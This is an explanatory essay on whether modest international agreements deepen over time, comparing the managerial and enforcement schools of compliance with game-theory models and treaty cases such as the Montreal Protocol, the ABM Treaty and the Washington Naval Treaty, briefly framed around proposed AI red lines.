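# Starting with shallow international agreements and deepening them later

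## What it means to start shallow and deepen later

Governments negotiating over a shared problem, such as pollution or an arms race, often cannot agree on strict rules. They can sign a modest agreement and try to strengthen it later, or hold out for a strict one that may come late or never. In 1979, European and North American governments disagreed about how far to cut the air pollution that drifts across their borders. They signed a convention that committed them mainly to cooperate and report. Over the following decades they added eight protocols, which came to cover nearly all the important air pollutants (Gehring, 2007, *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*). Other modest agreements led to little. Lawyers came to call a 1940 convention on nature protection in the Americas a "sleeping treaty" because it created no body that could amend or administer it. Governments face the same choice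 over proposed international red lines on AI, which are agreed prohibitions on specific AI behaviours or uses.

On one view, modest agreements make stricter ones easier to reach later. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, describe treaty-making as a learning process in which governments work out, and sometimes revise, what they take their own interests to be. A government that has joined a weak agreement, sent officials to its meetings and reported its own figures may come to accept limits it would have refused at the start. Two schools of thought tend to support this view. The managerial school traces most breaches to unclear rules, weak capacity or changed circumstances. The transformational school holds that taking part in a broad, undemanding agreement changes what states want. Bodansky (2012), in *A Tale of Two Architectures*, cautiously applied the argument to climate policy,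 saying that letting countries set their own pledges gives them time to learn and develop trust but is unlikely to produce the necessary emission cuts by itself.

The opposing answer is that an agreement can go only as deep as states' incentives and means of enforcement allow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them, so they would gain almost nothing by cheating even if they went unpunished. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting and so, according to the enforcement school, need stronger penalties. If that is right, compliance with a shallow agreement is poor evidence that the same states would comply with a deep one. The shallow agreement may still be worth having, but signing it does little to change the incentives and means of enforcement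 that kept it shallow.

### Depth, breadth, compliance and legal force

Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. (Trade specialists often use the word differently, for rules that reach behind the border into domestic standards.) A shallow agreement requires little or no departure, even if its targets look ambitious. Since nobody can observe what states would have done without the agreement, depth can only be estimated. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conditions at the time of signing or a continuation of the earlier trend as a rough baseline.

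How deep a treaty looks can depend on the baseline. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant a year and is already closing its oldest power plants because they cost too much to run. Without a treaty, its emissions would fall to 80 within ten years. It signs a treaty that caps emissions at 85. Ten years later it emits 80 units, so it complies in full even though the treaty has had no effect. The treaty seems to require a cut of 15 units if the baseline is emissions at signing, but it requires no cut from the level emissions would have reached anyway.

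Now suppose the cap had been 50 and the country, after some effort, had cut its emissions to 60. It would be in breach of the treaty, even though the treaty had reduced its emissions by 20 units.

Compliance is different from effect. Compliance is conduct that matches what an agreement requires, whether or not the agreement caused it. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, takes a similar definition from the political scientist Oran Young and warns that a poorly designed agreement can achieve high compliance without much impact on the problem. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, defines effect using a test that lawyers use for causation, under which a rule is effective if the state would have acted differently without it. Meyer's example of compliance without effect is Russia under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with binding emission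 targets. The protocol measured cuts from 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia's emissions had already fallen enormously by the time it ratified.

An agreement can fail at its purpose even when states fully comply with it. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention stayed within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

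Breadth is how many states take part in an agreement, and which ones. An agreement can have either breadth or depth without the other. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, cites the then-new treaty banning landmines, which was far stricter than the existing rules. More than a hundred states were ready to sign it, but Russia, China, India and Pakistan were among those that refused. The number of members doesn't reflect how much their absence mattered, since they had some of the largest armies.

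Legal force is also distinct from depth. Raustiala (2005) points out in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* that agreements vary in whether they bind states legally, whether they demand large changes in policy or merely ratify existing practice, and whether they include monitoring and sanctions or no review at all. A treaty can be legally binding and still have little substance. Political declarations can also matter a good deal. *Towards a Workable and Effective Climate Regime*, a 2015 volume on climate policy, gives the example of the 1975 Helsinki Accords, a non-binding Cold War agreement that arguably influenced states more than comparable legal ones did.

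### Two kinds of agreement

Whether a shallow agreement can be deepened depends partly on why states comply with it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models. In both tables below, the numbers are invented, higher numbers are better, and State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

In a coordination game, no side gains by being the only one to break an agreed rule. Suppose two states need a common procedure for warning each other of a nuclear accident. State A prefers procedure 1 and State B prefers procedure 2, but neither benefits if they use different procedures.

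| | B uses procedure 1 | B uses procedure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses procedure 1** | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses procedure 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

The two states may argue at length over which procedure to adopt. But once they have settled on procedure 1, switching alone would cut State A's payoff from 4 to 0 and State B's from 3 to 0, so the agreement needs no penalties. Downs puts rules for international bank transfers and for emergencies at sea in the same class.

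In a prisoner's dilemma, all sides gain if all cooperate, but each gains more by cheating while the others cooperate. Here two states have promised to cut their tariffs.

| | B keeps its promise | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State B keeps its promise, State A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If State B cheats, State A gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by cooperating. State A does better by cheating in both cases, and the same holds for State B, so two states that meet only once end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

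States usually meet again, and this can make cooperation possible. A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in the current round, but if the other side then refuses ever to cooperate again, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Whether the threat of that loss deters cheating depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values the next round compared with this one. At a discount factor of 0.95, a gain of 100 in the next round is worth 95 now. With the payoffs above, the threat deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

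An agreement may begin as a coordination game and turn into a prisoner's dilemma as it deepens. Downs expects new international bodies to start with coordination, because mistrust is highest at that stage and a rule that nobody wants to break is the easiest to agree on. Early agreements in two Asian regional groupings, ASEAN and APEC, often did little more than state principles or set up a forum for talks. Such agreements can run smoothly for years without anyone learning whether their members would resist a real temptation to cheat.

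Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states nearly always have to bargain first over which of several possible deals to adopt, which resembles a coordination problem, and then enforce the deal, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. States that care a lot about the future are easier to deter from cheating, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for longer. Even a first agreement that requires little may therefore be slow to negotiate. If governments expect it to shape everything that follows, they have reason to bargain hard over it.

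### How agreements deepen

The simplest way to deepen an agreement is to tighten its limits, but members can also widen its scope. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did both. Gehring lists four rounds of amendment between 1990 and 1999 that sped up the cuts and added new substances. Sometimes members replace one kind of rule with a stricter one. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste first required exporters to obtain the importing country's consent, and its parties later moved to an almost total ban on exports from the industrialised members of the OECD to countries outside it.

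Inspection and penalties can add depth even when the limit stays the same, because they make states do more of what they have already promised. Under the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling. Downs and colleagues report that when governments created the WTO, they made rulings and permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected. Finally, states can turn a political declaration into a binding treaty. This adds depth only if governments then behave differently, so it is best to treat a new signature as a possible cause of deepening and to check separately whether their conduct changes.

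Governments usually do this through a framework convention followed by protocols. They first adopt a convention that describes the problem, states broad aims and sets up a regular conference of the member states, often with a permanent secretariat. They leave specific limits to the protocols, which are further treaties under the convention. *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), an article in the World Health Organization's bulletin, states the premise of this approach, which is that dividing obligations into smaller, more manageable pieces helps to advance the overall goal.

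A framework convention does not have to be shallow. When Mediterranean states adopted a convention against sea pollution in 1976, no state could ratify it without also accepting two protocols with substantive rules. Later conventions on air pollution, the ozone layer and climate change set no hard limits on emissions because, Gehring explains, the governments could not agree on any. In these later cases, the framework convention became a way of starting shallow.

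Gehring argues that the convention nonetheless changes later negotiations. It settles which states take part and how they make decisions. It also puts steady pressure on reluctant governments, which must keep responding to other members, domestic groups and new scientific findings. The 1992 climate convention, for instance, required governments to compile greenhouse gas inventories and draw up national strategies. Work on new rules often begins before the convention enters into force.

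Scholars disagree about how much the form itself achieves. Gehring notes that the negotiation scholar Lawrence Susskind called the approach "fundamentally flawed". Matz-Lück (2009) is more moderate, arguing in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* that the technique has benefits over separate piecemeal treaties but has no fixed model. Matz-Lück also argues that conventions and protocols are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements, since the ordinary law of treaties applies to both.

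### What would count as evidence

Compliance rates cannot settle the dispute. They may be high because states chose easy agreements, and they may be low because, as Meyer observes, some governments join human rights treaties expecting to fall short, hoping that the resulting pressure will improve conduct over time.

A change in what member states want would be better evidence for the optimistic view. If that view is right, governments inside a weak agreement should come to support stricter rules sooner than similar governments outside it, and some of them should do so before anyone threatens them with penalties. The evidence would be stronger still if they cited measurements or studies that the agreement had produced as their reasons.

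Downs and colleagues propose what they consider perhaps the best test of the enforcement view, which is to examine a policy area where the rules have grown steadily stricter and see whether the penalties have grown too. A deep agreement that lasted without real enforcement, even though its members had much to gain by cheating, would count against that view. The test is a good way to learn whether deep agreements need penalties, but it is less useful for judging a modest start, since years of cooperation under weak rules might be what made governments willing to accept penalties.

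For the strategy of starting shallow to have worked, the weak agreement must also have helped to bring about the strict one that followed. Often something else could have caused the strict agreement. The Paris Commission, which regulated marine pollution, decided to ban oil-based "muds", the fluids used in drilling, for new oil and gas wells. Downs attributes much of the ease of that decision to the development of water-based substitutes. Once a cheap alternative exists, governments may be ready for a ban whether or not they have discussed it for a decade.

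Applying Meyer's "but for" test to the whole sequence means asking whether the stricter rules would have come anyway, and if so, when. A first agreement may bring them forward by some years even if they would eventually have come without it. It may also delay them, if willing states spend years trying to persuade unwilling ones instead of going ahead in a smaller group. A case history supports the strategy only if the first agreement supplied something specific, such as data, a standing body or a change in a government's position, and there is reason to think the stricter rules would have come later or been weaker without it.

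## Why a modest agreement might lead to a deeper one

The belief that weak agreements grow stronger rests on a view of how governments behave after signing them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, set out that view in *On Compliance*, which became a central text of the managerial school. The paper is mainly about why states keep treaties, and its case for deepening them appears only in scattered remarks.

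### The presumption that states comply

Chayes and Chayes openly assume that states tend to comply with treaties. Lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that nearly every nation keeps nearly all its obligations nearly all the time, but Chayes and Chayes know of no data behind it and doubt that anyone could easily collect them. It is unclear, for instance, how a count should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They consider the opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, just as hard to prove. Since facts cannot settle the matter, they choose the assumption that is more useful for working out how to improve compliance.

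They offer three reasons for finding it plausible. First, following an existing rule saves a government the effort of deciding the same question again and again, and an official who proposes an outright breach has a lot of persuading to do. Second, treaties reflect the interests of the states that made them, because no state has to sign. Third, governments regard treaties as law and react strongly when others break them. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with a military or political move of its own. Building one in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would, they argue, have put the whole relationship at risk.

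The enforcement school could accept the point about interests, since Downs and colleagues also think that states mostly comply because their treaties suit them. The two sides disagree over whether a government's interests can shift after it signs.

### Why states fall short

When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think they rarely do so on purpose. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which there was serious doubt that the country would honour an inconvenient commitment. Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity or lack of time.

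The ABM Treaty required each side to place its early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that was allowed. A government's capacity to comply matters most when a treaty is meant to change what private firms and citizens do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur emissions by 30 per cent is much harder because power companies and drivers have to change their behaviour, which takes laws, inspectors and money. It also takes years, so a government may be in breach today and still be on course to comply.

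Chayes and Chayes propose remedies that follow from these causes. Members can settle disputes over wording, pay for technical help and make each other's conduct visible. If a government still falls short, the others keep asking it to explain itself. Once its excuses run out, it has to comply or defy the treaty openly, which they say is uncomfortable even for a powerful state. One example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. The United States had also applied pressure by linking the dispute to progress on future arms agreements.

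Downs doubts that these causes are as innocent as they look. Negotiators often leave the wording vague because they cannot agree, and vagueness lets them announce a deal anyway. Governments also decide how much to spend on carrying out a treaty. If members respond to poor compliance by sending money, other states may conclude that compliance is less urgent than they had thought.

The doubt about wording matters most for shallow agreements, since vague promises are a large part of what makes them shallow. Further talks can sharpen a promise that is vague because nobody yet knows enough to be precise, but if the parties left it vague because they disagree, the talks will run into the same disagreement.

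### How much non-compliance members accept

Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. Drivers on American interstate highways may average ten miles an hour over the limit, and most communities seem comfortable with that. Members of a treaty likewise tolerate some breaches as long as the treaty survives. The level of noncompliance they accept is a political decision that can change.

Members become stricter when a breach threatens to make the whole agreement collapse. In 1989, the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Any party could legally have opted out, but Japan, a major ivory trader, accepted the ban after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and the other parties threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto.

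Oil tankers provide a longer example. From 1954, governments limited how much oily ballast water a tanker could discharge on a voyage. Captains were so hard to monitor at sea that even much stricter limits achieved little. In 1978, governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which shipping authorities could easily check. Compliance was nearly 100 per cent, and the new ships discharged almost no oil.

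In this case a strong rule replaced a weak one, although it took 24 years. The failure of the discharge limits presumably helped governments see what kind of rule would work. But Chayes and Chayes also point to political changes outside the treaty. The balance between environmental and shipping interests had shifted in member countries, and the major oil companies had changed sides under pressure from environmentalists.

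Compliance figures are useful for tracking changes like this within a single agreement, though they are a poor measure of depth. Putnam (2019) argues that scholars over-corrected in response to Downs and colleagues when they stopped studying compliance, because this makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour.

### How a first agreement could change what follows

Chayes and Chayes write that governments may still agree on a looser commitment when they doubt that strict rules would be kept. Such a commitment, they argue, "may be the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem", although critics tend to dismiss it as the lowest common denominator. They later say that when an agreement needs many members and some are short of money or staff, a common solution is to start with undemanding obligations and add to them as members gain experience.

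The International Labour Organization is an early example of this pattern. Its members at first promised only to submit the conventions it drafted to their own legislatures or other competent authorities. It then produced a series of specific conventions on labour rights and working conditions.

Their reply says only that a loose agreement may lead to a deeper one, and they do not estimate how often this happens. Their article suggests several ways it could, each of which depends on an assumption.

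Negotiation can change what a government thinks its interests are. Before the United States could take a position in arms control talks, the State and Defense departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and several other bodies had to settle it among themselves. Governments then repeated the process with each other, sometimes for years. Chayes and Chayes believe that these slow deliberations favour long-term interests over immediate pressures. This assumes that governments start out partly unsure of their interests and that what negotiators learn reaches the people who decide, neither of which is guaranteed. For example, the United States sponsored the UN talks on the law of the sea, but after more than ten years of negotiation, a new administration rejected the result.

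Officials and domestic groups can also gain a stake in an agreement. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec recalled that for most of its first decade, meetings of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it. Many of them would have been personally embarrassed if their governments had broken the rules. Campaign groups gain a similar stake because they can hold their governments to what was agreed. This works only if such people keep their influence. It may also do more to protect an agreement than to deepen it, since officials who are proud of a set of rules could resist changing them.

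Reporting can give governments a shared set of facts, but this helps mainly if uncertainty is what holds them back. If they already understand the problem and disagree about who should pay, better figures will not help much. States also have to submit the reports, and Chayes and Chayes call their record generally disappointing. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully met its reporting requirements. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

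Even a weak commitment leads others to expect that a government will keep it, so the government has to consider how they would react if it didn't. It also lets each side find out, without risking much, whether the other keeps its word. The people who expect a government to keep its commitments can include its own citizens. Chayes and Chayes argue that human rights agreements, which some governments signed without seriously meaning to honour them, helped to set off the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe. But a commitment has to be definite to create such expectations. A promise to cooperate as far as one's capabilities allow is almost impossible to break, so hardly anyone will notice if a government does nothing.

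The last mechanism is procedural. Amending a treaty is slow because members have to ratify the change, and unhappy members can block or avoid it. Lawyers have therefore devised shortcuts:

- A treaty body can reinterpret the text. The International Monetary Fund's board used this power to settle whether the fund could attach conditions to its lending.
- Members can adopt technical rules by a special majority, often with a right to opt out. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets operating and safety rules by vote.
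- Drafters can put details in an annex that members can change by vote.

*New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes a broader version of the idea, in which open participation and continual revision gradually become established practice.

Procedures are the easiest of these mechanisms to verify, because anyone can look up which rules members adopted under them. But governments have to accept these procedures at the start, when they trust each other least. A government that fears strict rules has good reason to refuse a voting procedure that could later impose them.

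### The transformational school

The managerial school is mainly concerned with keeping states in line with what they have already promised. The transformational school makes a stronger claim about what they will promise next. As Downs describes it, states that take part in joint discussions and receive new information change their preferences. One change reinforces another, and members come to want more and more cooperation. Downs reports four design rules that follow from this:

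1. **Near-universal membership.** If taking part changes minds, the states with little interest in cooperating are the ones that most need to be inside.
2. **Soft first obligations.** The agreement should contain few, if any, specific targets or deadlines, so that joining costs little.
3. **Near-unanimous decisions.** Members can then be confident that nobody will tighten the rules without their consent.
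4. **No coercion.** Members should deal with poor compliance through consultation. Penalties would deter states from joining and make those inside less willing to talk openly.

Some supporters would even say "implementation" instead of "noncompliance", because they think accusing a state of a breach turns a shared problem into a dispute.

This summary comes from a critic, Downs, who took the rules from an unpublished manuscript he wrote with colleagues. He quotes two supporters, the lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, who favoured a softer approach to shared rivers and lakes because it would build confidence and encourage more states to take part. Brunnée and Toope (2011) later set out a general theory in *Interactional international law*, arguing that shared understandings shape how states see themselves and form their interests. In their view, legal obligation is a commitment that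 states have made their own, and it doesn't depend on a threatened penalty. They also hold that law becomes legitimate through broad participation by civil society groups and individuals as well as states.

Brunnée and Toope's theory supports wide membership and sparing use of penalties. It gives much less support to soft first obligations, and near-unanimous voting does not follow from it. They borrow eight tests of good law from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, including that rules should be clear and that officials should act in line with them. A vague declaration does badly on clarity. They also warn that shared values remain "lofty rhetoric" unless people keep putting them into practice.

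They are also more cautious about where the process leads than Downs's summary suggests. They argue that shared understandings can fade as well as grow. They credit the climate negotiations with sustaining, for more than twenty years, a community of people who shared expertise while pursuing competing goals, but describe the substantive rules as still unfinished. They wrote this more than a decade after Downs's critique, so their views may have changed by then.

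Treaty-makers already use part of this approach. Scott (2018) notes that environmental treaties use flexible obligations, which differ between states, to try to engage as many countries as possible. The approach's popularity is weak evidence that it deepens agreements.

### Catalytic cooperation

Downs's main alternative explanation is that governments change their positions when prices or technology change, and that persuasion has little to do with it. American chemical companies had substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals before they lobbied for a ban, and reconnaissance satellites made arms control easier by reducing the need for inspectors on the ground. Downs adds that concern for the environment closely tracks income per head, which would be surprising if discussion and information were the main causes.

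The political scientist Thomas Hale accepts that costs matter, but in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2018) he proposed that a critical mass of first movers can gradually change the costs and benefits of cooperation for everyone else. A later article of the same name (2020) identifies three features of climate policy that make this possible. Some actions benefit the country that takes them as well as the world, as when burning less coal cleans the local air. Countries also differ in how much they want to act. Finally, returns increase, meaning that each country's action makes later action cheaper or more attractive. In Good Authority (2020), a political science website, Hale gives the example of California and Germany, whose early investments in renewable energy helped lower its price until it could compete with fossil fuels.

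Suppose a clean technology costs the first country 100 to adopt, and the cost falls by 10 each time another country adopts it. The numbers are invented, and the benefits include only what each country gets for itself.

| Country | Benefit to itself | Cost when its turn comes | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 100 | Yes |
| B | 95 | 90 | Yes |
| C | 85 | 80 | Yes |
| D | 75 | 70 | Yes |
| E | 40 | 60 | No |

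Four countries adopt the technology without any threat of punishment. But if Country A's benefit were 95 instead of 105, nobody would go first. An agreement that raised Country A's benefit by slightly more than 5 would then lead all four to adopt it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by cheating whatever the other side does. Hale claims that parts of climate policy are more like the example in the table, so the main obstacle is getting started.

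Hale sees the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as built for this purpose. Countries choose their own pledges toward a global goal and make new ones every five years, with reviews meant to help them learn. Hale acknowledges that the agreement has no means of coercing laggards. Industries that depend on fossil fuels, and the countries that depend on those industries, will probably fight harder as the transition advances. As with Country E, falling costs may never be enough for them.

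If Hale is right, incentives are not fixed, and a shallow agreement could deepen without anyone changing their values. But the agreement has to cause some of the early action, and California and Germany made much of their investment under their own laws before the Paris Agreement existed. Cooperating also has to become less burdensome as more states do it. That is plausible for solar panels but much less so for a promise to give up a weapon, because a weapon may be more valuable to a state when no other state has it.

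### Three objections from Downs

Downs accepts that discussion can change a government's mind but asks how often it does. Negotiations between Taiwan and China, between the two Koreas, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus had gone on without visibly changing what either side wanted. These are hard cases, because each concerns who should govern a territory, and one side's gain is largely the other's loss. Pollution and trade leave more room for both sides to benefit. Still, supporters of the transformational view need more than a few successes, and Downs's comparison of environmental treaties counts against them, because broad, soft agreements did worse than narrow, enforced ones.

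Downs also points out that campaigners and the media carry information to non-members, and nobody has shown that non-members hold back because they know less. This weakens the claim that information turns members into supporters of stricter rules. The agreement's reporting still has a use, because someone has to produce the information before it can spread. Non-members also miss the experience of compiling their own figures and defending them in meetings. If the information spreads, comparing members with non-members will understate the agreement's effect, since both groups will have learned from it.

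The objection to unanimity is harder to answer. If nearly every member has to agree, progress depends on the states most resistant to change. Downs imagines that France and Germany had first brought Britain into an agreement weak enough for it to accept, instead of founding the European Coal and Steel Community. Waiting for British preferences to shift might have delayed European integration by years.

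However, an agreement can start shallow without giving every member a veto. Members can tighten technical rules by majority vote, as in aviation, or each can raise its own pledge without asking the others, as under the Paris Agreement. The drawback is that reluctant states can stay behind. In some areas that would defeat the purpose, and Downs accepts that a more inclusive approach may then be better. For example, developing countries could agree to ban research on missile defence, but this would achieve very little while the states capable of building such systems stayed out.

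## Why incentives might set the depth of an agreement

Downs and colleagues agree with the managerial school on most of the facts, including that states comply with most treaties and that other members seldom punish violations. But they reject the school's advice that governments could deepen their agreements by managing compliance problems well, without paying much attention to penalties.

### The selection problem

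The objection starts with a story about school orchestras. A music teacher writes in an education journal that budget cuts are ruining school music. A school board member who supported such cuts suspects the teacher of self-interest, so she attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that has kept its music budget, and counts the mistakes. Orchestras in both districts make very few, even though the ones in her district now rehearse 75 per cent less. She concludes that rehearsals do nothing for orchestras and mainly benefit music teachers.

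Downs and colleagues argue that governments choose which treaties to make with compliance in mind, because they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break repeatedly. An orchestra short of rehearsal time can similarly avoid embarrassment by choosing Haydn over Mahler or Stravinsky. A high compliance rate might mean that states would keep any treaty without enforcement, or that they only sign treaties that need none. Because the rate would be high in either case, a researcher has to account for how difficult each treaty is to keep, which Downs and colleagues measure by its depth.

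The rarity of punishment is weak evidence that enforcement matters little. Downs points out that governments seldom have to carry out a threat that works. Private settlements are weak evidence too, because governments may settle knowing that a formal ruling would come next, much as defendants accept plea bargains because they could otherwise face a trial.

### A model of tariff cuts

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading states to show why deeper treaties should need more enforcement. In each round, each state picks a tariff. They face a prisoner's dilemma, and are tempted to cheat because protected industries reward politicians with votes and money. Tariffs can vary in size, so a treaty can require a small cut or a large one, and a state can cheat a little or a lot.

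Downs and colleagues then work through an example:

1. Without a treaty, each state charges a tariff of 100 per cent.
2. A treaty commits both to the same cut. Each gains from the other's lower tariff and gives up some of its own protection.
3. A state that cheats raises its tariff again while the other keeps its tariff low. It does better than it would under the treaty, but only for one round.
4. The other state then abandons the treaty for a fixed number of rounds, and both go back to high tariffs. In the harshest version, known as the "grim strategy", it never returns to the treaty.
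5. The treaty holds if the cheat would lose at least as much in the punishment rounds as it gained by cheating. The discount factor is 0.95.

A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threat of two rounds of punishment. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of endless punishment supports a cut of only 37.19 per cent. Both states would gain from larger cuts, but neither could trust the other to keep the bargain, so tariffs stay at about 63 per cent of their original level.

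The ceiling exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. At 100 per cent, each state has the tariff that suits it best, so a small cut does it almost no harm, and the other side's cut benefits it immediately. Larger cuts take each state further from its preferred tariff and make returning to it more attractive. In an approximation that Downs and colleagues give in an appendix, the extra gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut. Doubling a small cut therefore roughly doubles the benefit of the treaty but quadruples the temptation to cheat.

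A simpler version with invented numbers shows how this produces a limit. Suppose each percentage point of a cut is worth 10 to each state in every round, and the extra gain from cheating is 10 times the square of the cut in percentage points.

| Cut in tariffs (percentage points) | Benefit of the treaty per round | Extra gain from cheating once | Rounds of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
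| 5 | 50 | 250 | 6 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 15 |
| 15 | 150 | 2,250 | 31 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | No number is enough |

At a discount factor of 0.95, losing 1 in every later round is equivalent to losing 19 now (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ and so on). In the last row, a state would gain 4,000 by cheating and lose at most 3,800 (19 times 200), so it cheats. The deepest treaty that can hold here is a cut of 19 points. If the states cared less about the future and had a discount factor of 0.9, the limit would fall to 9 points.

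The figure of 37.19 per cent is an illustration too. Downs and colleagues did not estimate it from trade data, and other assumptions would give another number. Their general result, that deeper treaties need heavier punishments, holds only where states face something like a prisoner's dilemma. They admit that their argument "fizzles" if such situations are much rarer than game theorists think, and that this is hard to check because nobody can directly observe how much a government values each outcome.

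The punishment in the model is a return to high tariffs, but any response that hurts the violator enough would work, even if it doesn't match the offence or compensate the victim. Downs lists options such as withholding a promised loan or halting talks on an unrelated subject. Members of a pollution treaty are unlikely to pollute on purpose in response to a breach, but they might police their own industries less strictly so that those industries can compete with the violator's. Punishing is harder when many states share a benefit such as cleaner air, because nobody can exclude the violator from it and each member has less reason to take on the burden of punishing.

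In this model, starting shallow does not help states go deeper later. Two states that have kept a 5 per cent cut for twenty years face the same limit on depth as two states that have just met. To go deeper, they need a smaller temptation, a larger benefit, more concern for the future or a stronger punishment, and keeping easy promises provides none of these. This is partly because, in the model, each state already knows what the other wants, so a trial period would teach them nothing new.

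A weak agreement could still increase how deep a later agreement can go, in ways that fit the model. For instance, it might set up inspectors or a court that members could later give real powers. The first agreement would then have helped, although the deeper one would still depend on enforcement.

### Agreements that required little

If penalties hardly matter, Downs and colleagues reason, there should be many agreements in which states changed their behavior dramatically with little enforcement. They looked first at the arms control agreements the United States had made since 1945. Some, such as the hotline agreement with the Soviet Union, do not limit weapons at all. The Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties do, but they cover places where neither superpower had a cost-effective plan for major weapons or a military mission that required them. Both schools would expect a clean record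 of compliance with these treaties.

Downs and colleagues also considered the 1972 ABM Treaty shallow when the superpowers signed it, because neither side then had the technology or the budget for a large missile defence system. As the technology improved, the United States would have built a larger system without the treaty, so the treaty became deeper although its central promise stayed the same. They expected the stronger state to begin resisting the treaty's limits, and by 1996 they thought this was happening. An agreement can evidently become too deep for its existing enforcement without anyone deciding to deepen it.

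They also judged the SALT agreements and the Montreal Protocol shallow, but conceded that some later arms treaties, including START, required much larger cuts.

Downs and colleagues give the Mediterranean Plan, a regional programme against sea pollution that other scholars had praised as a success for scientific experts, as an example of a soft agreement that failed. They argue that governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and then provided no means of enforcing what was left. Pollution rose, and fishing crews widely ignored a European ban on drift nets longer than 2.5 kilometres. Gehring is less critical, and credits the Mediterranean states with accepting substantive rules from the start. The case shows that a soft agreement can stay soft, but even on the harsher account it is weaker evidence about enforcement than it seems. If the rules required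 almost nothing, even perfect compliance would not have protected the sea, so the case can't show whether penalties would have made a stricter agreement work.

### Deliberate cheating

Downs and colleagues also looked at violations, which they think the selection problem distorts less. States may make few treaties that they could gain by violating, but those treaties should produce more than their share of violations. If the managerial school is right, even these violations should rarely be deliberate.

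The Washington Naval Treaty, which came into force in 1923, limited the warships of the leading naval powers. Downs and colleagues describe it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. It allowed members to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser Atago and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent over their announced size. The Japanese battleship Yamato, which Downs and colleagues also cite, is a poor example. It was 95 per cent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.

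Some of the trouble came from vague wording. Japan had promised not to fortify the Pacific islands it governed, but the treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification". The tonnage limits were numerical, though, and states that could build oversized warships could also have built smaller ones. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew about. In their view, better monitoring would have helped only if governments had been willing to act on what they learned.

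The case is good evidence that states cheat deliberately when a treaty constrains them and nobody responds. The treaty may still have restrained them, since a cruiser 20 per cent over the limit could be smaller than the one a navy would have built without a limit. The case also shows that governments can sign a demanding agreement without first securing reliable enforcement, although this one did not hold up well.

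Fishing agreements followed a similar pattern. Eleven international commissions set rules that members often broke. Monitoring catches is expensive, but many of the worst offenders were rich countries that could have paid for it. Each government saw little reason to restrain its fishing crews while others ignored the rules. According to Downs and colleagues, matters improved when coastal states gained 200-mile exclusive economic zones, which made enforcement much easier. In April 1995, negotiators settled a long dispute over North Atlantic fishing with an agreement that combined elaborate checks with stiff fines.

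### Oil tankers

Both schools cite the switch from discharge limits to separate ballast tanks as support. The managerial school says the switch succeeded because inspectors could easily check compliance with the new rule.

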